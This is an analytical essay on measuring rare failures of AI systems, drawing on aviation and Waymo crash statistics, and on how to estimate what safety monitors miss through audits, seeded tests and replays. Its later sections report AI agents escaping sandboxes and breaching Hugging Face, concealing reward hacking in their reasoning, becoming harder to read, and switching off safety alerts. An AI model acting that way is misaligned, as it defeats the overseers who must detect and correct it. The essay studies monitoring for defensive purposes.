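Aircraft software receives known kinds of input, such as airspeed and control positions, and one hour of flight is much like another. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that failure rates are harder to measure for general-purpose AI because people can ask it to do practically anything. Its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unbounded, so no evaluation programme "can close the denominator of the failure probability". A developer might find two failures in a million test prompts, but a different million, equally reasonable as a test, could produce 200 failures or none.

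Navaie also thinks that one in a billion is useful for AI only as an analogy, not as a target. AI alignment lacks aviation's records for calculating base rates, its well-defined ways of failing, and its fairly stable conditions. Navaie takes from aviation the principle that stronger evidence is necessary where a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse.

The argument about the denominator is convincing against a claim about a model in general, such as "this model gives dangerous help once in a million requests". It is weaker against a claim about one service over one month. The sessions an operator ran in June are a definite population, so correctly judging a random sample of them would give an ordinary estimate of June's failure rate. The problem returns when the operator applies that estimate to July, when customers may have found new uses for the agent.

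### What 275 million miles would show about a car

Self-driving cars are the best available case for testing the sceptics' argument, because they have a clear unit of exposure, severe failures that are hard to hide, and a human record for comparison. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The rule of three gives this figure by dividing 3 by the human death rate. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

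A safe car could also fail the test. A car twice as safe as a human driver would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only about a 22% chance of causing none. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Showing that self-driving cars are better than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes even more miles. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates use a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a different criterion for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection to these estimates is fair, but it does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which follows directly from the probability of a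 clean record.

*Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, analysed the first million miles that Waymo's driverless taxis travelled with nobody at the wheel and found no reported injuries. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as three injury crashes per million miles. Benchmarks for human drivers range from about 2.8 to 3.9, depending on the study and the cities, so this result was barely enough to suggest that the cars were no worse than people. It could not rule out a death rate 275 times the national average.

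Much more evidence exists now. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower crash rates than the human benchmarks on all three outcomes studied: any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% interval 87% to 99%).

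Newer figures come from Waymo itself and have not been peer reviewed. EVwire, a trade publication, reports Waymo's totals for more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. Waymo gives each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, which together show roughly how many crashes were expected under the human benchmark and how many happened. The ranges below are calculated from those counts and treat the benchmark as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

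| Crash outcome | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |

Waymo's cars therefore very probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate. They now seem to have fewer serious-injury crashes too, but that estimate is based on only about three crashes, and a few more would change it noticeably.

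Deaths are still too rare to show whether driverless taxis cause fewer of them per mile than human drivers do. At the national average, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would still have about a 9% chance of causing none. The national average also includes rural roads and motorways, so it may be the wrong comparison for city taxis. In one edition of its city charts, Waymo left out Atlanta because its cars had not yet driven enough miles there.

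More miles will improve estimates of deaths from ordinary crashes, but they will help much less in estimating the risk of a failure that affects the whole fleet at once. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but if a faulty update made every car ignore a certain kind of signal, thousands of cars would fail on the same day. The number of trials relevant to that risk is closer to the number of updates than to the number of miles. AI models have the same weakness on a larger scale, since millions of sessions may depend on a single set of weights.

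### Crash counts and what they can compare

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* why comparing companies by their crashes in public records usually fails, even when every entry is accurate. They use two American sources. California collected reports of disengagements, in which a test vehicle left automated mode, together with the miles driven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes. Regulators designed both reporting systems to monitor companies, not to rank them, and California's motor vehicle department says so about its reports.

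Lin and colleagues identify several ways such data can fail to match a claim about safety. One is construct mismatch, where the event people count is not the property they care about. For example, a cautious test driver who takes over early produces many disengagements, perhaps without any danger, and a company could halve its count by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Data on exposure can also be missing. The federal crash reports don't include miles driven, so a company with ten crashes in 20 million miles looks the same as one with ten crashes in 2 million miles.

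Even with a denominator, two fleets may have driven under different conditions, which is a domain mismatch. In Waymo's published figures by city, the human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or worse is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A company could cut its expected serious crashes by almost three-quarters by moving its cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, without changing the software.

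Finally, companies do not all capture the same events. A company that receives a constant stream of data from its cars may learn of crashes that another company would miss, so its safety record will look worse. Early reports may also be incomplete or unverified, and several reports may describe the same crash.

The Waymo studies avoid much of this because they use the company's mileage and benchmarks matched to its cities, but they have to get the mileage from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues offer no new safety estimates, and their proposed remedy, a written statement of how the evidence supports the claim, is only a concept so far. Their paper still transfers easily to AI agents as a checklist. For example, Anthropic's comparison of serious harm with and without its auto mode has problems of exposure, domain and capture.

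### Starting with some confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car, even though its engineers have spent years making it safe. In a December 2025 post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who revisited their problem with colleagues argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving can add to what people could already claim about the car's safety.

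Conservative Bayesian inference answers that question without asking engineers for a complete set of prior beliefs, which they would struggle to justify. They state only one or two beliefs, and the analyst then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose they have a prior confidence θ that the car's rate of fatal failures is at most ε. Let *h* be the human rate. The least favourable case is that a good car has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one is only just worse than a human driver, since such a bad car is the hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then at least

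θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*hn*)]

If the engineers start out 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than a human driver, they reach 95% confidence after about 76 million miles without a fatality, far fewer than 275 million. If they start out only 50% confident, they need about 300 million.

So prior confidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if it is justified. The post says that the method's assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but that the calculation is still useful because it shows how much evidence a claim would need even in the best case, and many claims fail that test. The method also helps little with the most demanding requirements. With the same 90% prior confidence, supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would still take about 830 million hours without a failure. For an AI model, it is also unclear where a justified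 90% would come from. A safety case might supply it, but then the live record would be confirming a judgement already supported mostly by other evidence.

### Counting smaller failures

Another reply is to count more frequent events that tend to precede the severe ones. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, and agents try forbidden commands more often than they destroy databases. If one precursor in 1,000 turns into a disaster, an operator can estimate the number of disasters by counting precursors and dividing by 1,000.

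This requires the ratio to hold for the new system, and Waymo's figures suggest that it may not. About one injury crash in 18 was serious in the human benchmark, compared with about one in 50 for Waymo's cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted eight or nine serious crashes, but about three occurred. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Here the error would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were. Another technology might have few minor failures for each severe one, and the same error could then make it look safer than it was.

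Counting precursors works best for accidents, where severe cases arise in the same way as mild ones. When AI agents misread instructions, they may well cause small and large accidents in a steady proportion, so counting the small ones is a sensible way to estimate how often large ones happen. But an agent that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm would produce no precursors to count.

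### Extrapolating from small tests

The most ambitious reply is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They try to predict failures that have never appeared in testing. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Each prompt therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a given attempt. Even if no test prompt has produced a harmful answer, some were more likely to produce one than others.

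Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test. If the highest scores follow a pattern common in the statistics of floods and other rare events, they form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in a typical 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 a one-in-a-thousand chance. The exponent has halved from −6 to −3, and a straight line means it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a chance of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18%. A developer that tested 1,000 prompts and never saw the behaviour would still have reason to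 expect it after release.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of these requests and compared them with the results from larger subsets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

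These are good results for such a hard problem, but the errors could be large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. Most of the tests also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less compute than measuring the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

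The method assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in scale. They expect it to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has ground-truth data at that scale to test this.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each and used 30% of the resulting prompts to estimate the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The estimates were reliable, but the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first, which made the test easier. Having paraphrases of the same query in both groups would have made it easier still.

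Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on a harder task, using prompts from real users that had been marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast based on 250 test prompts was too low for 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

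Their explanation supports the sceptics. A straight line fitted to common kinds of prompt describes only those kinds. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a rare kind that the model handles badly, a test of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. No forecasting method based only on common inputs can succeed when a model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Prompts that one model writes on request are probably more alike than prompts from thousands of different people, which may be why the earlier results were better.

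Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, by training the model so that its worst failures follow the trend used to predict them. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The work is at an early stage. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on the kinds of task used in training. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

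For now, extrapolation is more useful for warning of severe failures than for showing that a release is safe. If it predicts that failures are likely, a developer has good reason to delay the release. But a prediction that they are unlikely assumes that deployment won't bring rare, failure-causing inputs that the test could not have included.

### Limits on access, scale and capability

Sceptics can still accept the use of software in dangerous places. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which analysts could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. *Design for Validation* similarly advises that a system's reliability should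 not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

For the operator whose agents work overnight, this means limiting access. It can't show that agents destroy a customer's records less than once in 10 billion sessions, but it can keep backups that no agent can reach. Restoring deleted records would then take a few hours, and a rate of one in 10,000 might be tolerable. To test for that rate, the operator needs 30,000 randomly chosen sessions with no such failure, by the rule of three. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, which is a lot of work but possible. The backup and the agent also share few causes of failure, unlike two safeguards built on the same model.

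An operator can also limit scale. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an operator with no prior opinion has at least a 90% chance of getting through the next stage without a failure if that stage is no more than a ninth as long as the clean record so far. After 9 million clean sessions, the operator could run another million and then look again. Growth would be slow, and the calculation assumes that the operator would notice any failure.

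Neither option works for some harms. If a chatbot gives someone the missing step in making a weapon, restoring a backup cannot undo it, and a single session may be enough. Developers can then only limit capability, by removing dangerous material from the training data, restricting the most capable version to vetted users, or not releasing it. Navaie's principle also supports these limits, because these failures call for the strongest evidence and developers have the least evidence about them.

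All of these limits have drawbacks, and Waymo's case shows how serious they can be. If regulators had kept its cars off the road until someone proved that they caused fewer deaths than human drivers, people driving the same miles would have had about 45 more crashes with serious injuries than Waymo's cars did, by the company's figures. No one could have produced that proof, because it can come only from driving the cars. Regulators could accept learning from driving because one crash harms a few people, and engineers can study it before the next. An AI developer can learn in the same way about deleted files and leaked tokens, but not about a failure whose first occurrence would harm thousands.

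## Whether missed failures can be detected in a running system

An operator can learn from a deleted file or a leaked token only if somebody finds out about it. The operator whose monitor confirmed 90 serious unauthorised actions last month doesn't know whether the monitor missed 10 more or 910. Several kinds of measurement can narrow that range, but the operator has to plan them, and most work only for some kinds of failure.

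### Designing the measurement

The designer starts with a safety property narrow enough for two people to agree on whether it held. "The agent behaves safely" is too vague, but "The agent deletes no customer data without the user's authorisation" is workable, although someone still has to define authorisation.

The property then needs an observable event and a measure of exposure. For deletions, the event could be a delete command in the execution log that no user message authorised. The exposure could be all sessions or only delete commands, and the choice affects how the rate responds to changes in workload. Say agents ran 400,000 delete commands last month, 40 of them unauthorised, and this month customers assign twice as many clean-up jobs while the total number of sessions stays the same. If the agents behave exactly as before, they will make 80 unauthorised deletions. The rate per session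 doubles, which makes the agents look less safe, while the rate per delete command stays at one in 10,000.

Reviewers establish ground truth by reading the transcript and the execution log and deciding whether the user had authorised the deletion. They shouldn't see the monitor's verdict first, because people tend to agree with a verdict they have been shown. Two reviewers should judge at least some cases separately. If they disagree about one deletion in five, the miss rate is too uncertain to report to the nearest percentage point.

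The operator should set a threshold before anyone looks at the results, since people who choose one afterwards tend to set it just beyond them. The operator also has to decide in advance how to respond, who is responsible and by when, such as withdrawing the agents' permission to delete files within an hour of the third confirmed miss. Organisations often don't plan this response. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

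An operator might watch more than deletions. Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. The examples here are for agents that work overnight.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Deletions that no user authorised |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Sessions in which the monitor timed out |
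| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Users who misread the agent's morning report |
| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse it? | Attempts by outsiders to give the agent instructions |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Logs deleted before the required date |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on the people who used to do the work |

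Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. An unauthorised deletion is a functionality problem if the agent misread its instructions and a security problem if an outsider misled it. They found that people discussing functionality mostly asked how to monitor it, while those discussing compliance mostly asked what to monitor.

Many of the barriers they report are mundane. Monitoring costs money and needs staff who are hard to hire, and competitors who skip it can release sooner. Vendors add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them. A metric that suits one use may not suit another, and there are no trusted standards. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Ignoring it is a serious mistake for rare failures, because the uncertainty can be larger than the estimate.

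The draft TEVV-Athlon framework from NIST is a four-stage method for designing assessments around what an organisation wants to learn. Assessors choose "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For example, the operator might choose recall on unauthorised deletions as a block, with an audit and a round of planted test cases as events. Assessors have to say which concept each test informs, which would have exposed many of the vague metrics in use now. But the framework can't change the operator's main difficulty, which is that the failures are rare.

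### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers closely examine a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Because the sample is random, it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, which is the method's main advantage over planted tests.

Suppose the operator audits 5% of its unflagged sessions, or about 500,000, and the monitor missed ten failures. Each failure has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the audit finds none of the ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

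An audit that finds no misses still gives the operator a lower bound on recall. If the monitor missed *m* failures, the chance that the audit finds none of them is 0.95ᵐ, which drops to 5% when *m* is about 58. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that there were no more than 58 misses, so recall was at least 90 / (90 + 58), or 61%. That is far below the 90% the operator hoped to show, but it rules out the worse months that looked the same from the flags alone.

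| Misses in the month | Recall | Chance that a 5% audit finds none | Chance that a 0.3% audit finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 97% |
| 110 | 45% | 0.4% | 72% |
| 910 | 9% | Practically zero | 6% |

The last column shows a 0.3% audit because a larger one needs many more reviewers. At five minutes a session, a 5% audit would take about 250 people working full time. A 0.3% audit covers about 30,000 sessions a month, which fifteen people could review. If they found no missed failures, the operator could only say that recall was above roughly 8%.

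These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they recognise only half of the failures they see, a 5% audit is equivalent to a 2.5% audit. A clean result is then consistent with up to 118 misses and a recall as low as 43%, so it no longer rules out the month with 110 misses. An operator can measure this error by adding known failures to the reviewers' sample without telling them, then counting how many they find.

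A model could do the reading instead of 250 people, and at this scale it would probably have to. But the reviewing model may share blind spots with the monitor, especially if both come from the same developer. If so, the audit would keep finding no failures because the model would miss the same ones the monitor did. People should recheck some of the sessions the model cleared, even if they can manage only a few thousand.

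Two adjustments make an audit more productive. The first is to pool results over time. If the monitor missed ten failures a month, a 5% audit would find about six of the year's 120 misses, with only a 0.2% chance of finding none. A year with no misses found would therefore be good evidence of high recall if the agents, customers and monitor had not changed much, but few AI services stay the same for that long.

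The other is to sample more heavily where failures are likely, which finds more failures to fix but gives weaker evidence that few remain. Imagine that 200,000 of the unflagged sessions contain an irreversible command, and that eight of the ten misses are among them. With the same 500,000 reviews, the operator could read all of those sessions and 3% of the others. It would find all eight of those misses, while a uniform audit would find half a miss on average. However, if the 3% sample contained no misses, there could still be up to 96 among the sessions it was drawn from, which is more than the uniform audit's upper limit for all the unflagged sessions.

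Sessions may also be the wrong unit to sample. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that risk can build up over many interactions that each look acceptable, particularly where an agent keeps a memory. If a reviewer can see a failure only by reading three particular sessions together, a random 5% sample of sessions has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including all three. Sampling whole projects or customers would avoid this problem, but each one would take much longer to review.

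An audit also needs a threshold. The safety case for this monitor allowed 20 misses a month. With a 5% audit, the operator might decide to suspend overnight work if reviewers confirm three or more misses. A service with exactly 20 misses a month would reach this threshold in about 8% of months, and one with 110 misses would reach it in about 92%. The threshold therefore works reasonably well, but only if the operator can carry out the full 5% audit.

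The audit also raises a privacy problem, because someone must read the work of customers whose sessions showed no sign of trouble. Rao and colleagues report that participants wanted to know how to review logs without invading users' privacy, and that commitments to business customers can prevent companies from sharing the records at all.

### Seeded tests

Airports have a related problem, because a screener may work for a whole career without seeing a real bomb. Threat image projection solves part of it by occasionally inserting a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine shows that the threat was fictional. If the screener lets the bag through, the machine reports a miss. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener even though real threats are very rare.

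An AI operator can plant known failures in its live traffic in the same way. Suppose it plants 300 over a month and the monitor catches all of them. By the rule of three, the monitor misses at most about 1% of such cases. One miss in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. This takes far less work than an audit, because the operator already knows which cases are failures and nobody has to read half a million transcripts.

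A perfect score on seeded failures shows only that the monitor recognises what the testers already knew to look for. If agents took 200 serious unauthorised actions in the month and the monitor caught only the 90 that resembled the seeds, it would score 300 out of 300 on the seeds with a true recall of 45%. To learn more, the operator has to keep changing the seeds, ideally with help from people who did not build the monitor, and create a new family of seeds from every miss that an audit or a customer discovers.

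The seeds' placement matters too, because it determines what they test. Threat image projection tests whether the screener recognises a clear picture of a bomb, not whether the X-ray machine would have produced one. Likewise, putting fake transcripts into the monitor's queue tests the monitor's judgement but not whether real transcripts reach the queue. It is better to have an agent issue the seeded command in an ordinary session, aimed at decoy data so that a miss does no damage. This tests every step from the log to the person who has to respond, and shows how long that person took.

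Seeds also affect the people who review the flags. Without seeds, one flag in 112 is a real failure. With 300 seeds, about one in 27 is a failure, either real or seeded. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, so the seeds probably keep reviewers more alert. That is good for safety, but the measured performance may be better than the same reviewers would achieve without seeds.

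### Replay tests and shadow running

A replay test runs a control on the records of a past incident to see whether and when it would have responded. The incident is real, and the ground truth is usually excellent once investigators have finished with it. The test often shows when an alert would have arrived, which matters because an alert is much less useful after the damage is done.

Replaying a recorded incident can make a control look more effective than it is. A monitor that flagged everything would detect any incident within seconds, so the result means little unless the operator also reports how often the monitor flags ordinary work at the same setting. The replay also doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed the alert among the 10,000 others that month. And if the control would have interrupted the agent partway through, the recording can't show what the agent would have done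 next.

Shadow running, as in Anthropic's month-long trial of its weapons classifier, works well for measuring false alarms because the control only records its decisions and customers notice nothing. It is riskier for studying serious failures because the control doesn't stop them, so another control has to stop them at the same time.

An operator who runs a second monitor in shadow can also estimate how many failures both monitors missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose the first monitor has 90 confirmed catches and the second has 80, with 72 in common. The second monitor then found 80% of the failures that the first one found. If it also found 80% of all failures, there were 100 in total. The first monitor found 90 of them and the second found another eight,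 so both missed two.

The eight are confirmed misses with transcripts that engineers can study, so they are solid evidence, but the two are a guess that depends on the monitors' misses being unrelated. A month with 200 failures would produce the same counts if half of them were of a kind that neither monitor could recognise. Butler and Finelli's warning that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs applies here, since two monitors may well share a base model or training data. The operator should therefore treat 100 as a minimum.

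### OpenAI's monitoring system

Few developers have described a live monitoring system in detail. OpenAI did so after its agents escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not switched on in the evaluations where the incident began. The original failure was therefore a gap in coverage, which better recall would not have fixed.

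OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four layers followed by a human response. Early layers use little computing power, and later ones use more on fewer cases. The figures for the system are OpenAI's own.

| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged traffic goes to the reviewer, along with a random 5% of the rest |
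| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigator |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code to check evidence | Sensitive workloads get a further check; for others, it can alert people directly |
| 3: automated investigation | Transcripts compared with network logs and other records | Decides whether to alert a person |

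The random 5% sample is a check on the probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. If the probes missed 1,000 cases, about 50 would still reach the reviewer. This is a sensible design, and much better than assuming that the probes work. But the reviewer is a model, so the sample reveals only the misses that the model recognises. If a failure happens ten times, there is also the same 60% chance that the sample includes none of the ten.

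According to NDTV Profit, the 5% rule does not apply to OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs or to any internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. These skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. This is stricter than sampling because the reviewer covers everything. However, the random sample then provides no information about misses on OpenAI's most sensitive work, so the reviewer's own misses have to be measured another way. OpenAI's listed methods include audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming.

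High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Because an agent's turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An alert about a failure just after a check might then take 45 minutes to reach a person. That could be quick enough for an intrusion that develops over a day, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. Most of this system is what Manheim and Homewood call oversight, which limits harm after a failure has started.

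#### The replay and the September incident

OpenAI replayed the July behaviour with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune reports that the company believes this would have given its staff time to step in. That is plausible, because 30 hours would leave time to respond even if the first alert came overnight.

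However, OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident, and its engineers knew what the agents had done, which signs had appeared and when. Passing the replay was a necessary check, since a failure would have been alarming. But it is much weaker evidence about how the monitors would handle the next incident, which will differ in ways nobody knows. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI froze the monitors, ran them on incidents their designers had never studied, such as records from another company, and published the false-alarm rate at the same settings.

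The September incident is better evidence because the monitors could not have been tuned to a recording of it beforehand, and the people who received the alert responded to it. During a live training run, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning, and The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

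This is still only one case. Even if it were an unbiased test, one catch in one attempt would rule out only a recall below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. It is also somewhat biased, because an escape that the monitors missed and nobody noticed in some other way would not be counted. The September failure also resembled the July one, since both began when a model reached the internet from somewhere that should have had no access to it.

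OpenAI could better measure how many escapes its monitors catch, because a connection to the outside leaves a record in the network equipment, whatever the agent's transcript contains. Starting from these logs, OpenAI could list every outside connection from a supposedly isolated environment and check what share the monitors had flagged, which would give a recall figure for one important kind of failure. Layer 3 already compares transcripts with network logs, but only for cases that earlier layers have passed to it. Deception leaves no comparable record, so the recall figure for escapes could not be used as an estimate for deception.

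OpenAI knows less about how well the monitoring system works outside the company. It has adapted the system for some external uses of its most capable models, but flagged cases there do not routinely go to its human reviewers, partly to protect customers' privacy. Instead, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This is a reasonable way to respect privacy, but it leaves customers with most of the evidence about whether a flag was right. OpenAI can learn the system's false-alarm rate or recall in those settings only if customers share that evidence.

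### Controls that prevent the outcome they are judged by

Hospitals that use prediction models have run into a problem that better sampling would not solve. Suppose a model warns doctors when a patient is likely to get worse. It flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would get worse without early treatment, and misses 20 others who get worse. Its recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Doctors treat the flagged patients at once, and 45 of the 60 stay well.

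An analyst who later looks at the records finds 15 flagged patients who deteriorated and 20 unflagged ones. Recall appears to be 15 out of 35, or 43%, and only 15 of the 100 warnings seem to have been correct. More effective treatment makes the model look worse. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

A monitor that blocks dangerous commands destroys evidence in the same way. When it stops a deletion, no customer complains about a missing database, so a team that counts complaints will conclude that most blocks were unnecessary. The easiest remedy is to count attempts instead of damage. Reviewers can then judge a blocked command from the transcript, much as they would one that ran.

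This works well for a clear case such as deleting a production database, but less well when the harm depends on what would have happened next. For example, an agent that copies a password into a temporary file may be about to leak it, or may be about to finish an authorised login and delete the file. If the monitor stops the agent at that point, reviewers have to guess which it would have done.

Doctors can sometimes run a randomised trial in which some patients' warnings stay hidden, but not where that would endanger people. An AI operator can instead copy the session, make the command appear to succeed in the copy, and let the agent continue without real consequences. OpenAI already uses a similar technique to compare models. It takes records of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a separate language model simulate the agent's tools. If the simulated tools give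 inconsistent answers, the agent may notice that the environment is artificial and behave differently, so the copy provides weaker ground truth than the real session would have.

### Reasoning that monitors can no longer read

Several of OpenAI's layers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from such material what the model is doing. Researchers can test it by introducing something that changes the model's behaviour, such as a hint at the right answer, and checking whether a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell that the model used it.

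OpenAI has committed to reporting results of this kind in the system cards for its future frontier reasoning models, and has added them to some older cards. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models and significantly lower results than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also warned that if later models declined as much, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current monitors.

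Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, which OpenAI says it did not intend. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, called this loss of insight "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face" in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). She has a point in one respect, because a company can close a gap in its sandbox within days, but nobody yet knows how to reliably make a model's reasoning readable again.

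Losing an agent's written reasoning matters more for some safety properties than others. Anthropic's monitor for coding agents never reads the agent's commentary, so it is unaffected when an agent writes less of it. For a property such as "deletes no data without authorisation", the command and the user's messages contain most of what a reviewer needs. But judging whether a model is deceiving its user or trying to manipulate an evaluation depends on why it acted, and its written reasoning may be the only direct evidence of that.

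Seeded tests can also miss a drop in monitorability. Suppose the operator made its 300 seeds from an older model's transcripts, in which the agent spelled out its intentions. If the operator then switches to a model that writes less, the monitor will still catch all 300 seeds, but its recall on real failures will fall. The operator therefore needs to make a new set of seeds from the transcripts of each new model it deploys.

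Developers can accidentally make failures harder to detect. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI says it has observed agents that continued to exploit flaws in how training rewarded them while concealing this in their reasoning. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in the training data. This protects the monitor's ability to detect misconduct, but the model keeps any reward the misconduct earned, so OpenAI has to correct the behaviour by some other means.

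### Monitoring that lapses unnoticed

All the calculations so far assume that the monitor was running. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026). Kasneci and Kasneci consider failures of this type especially serious because they weaken people's ability to notice other failures.

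A lapse in monitoring is hard to spot from the monitor's output. Suppose a configuration error leaves 2% of sessions unmonitored. The operator would expect about 88 confirmed catches in the month instead of 90, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the whole monitor went down for a day, the dashboard would show no catches, as it could on a day when there were no failures to catch.

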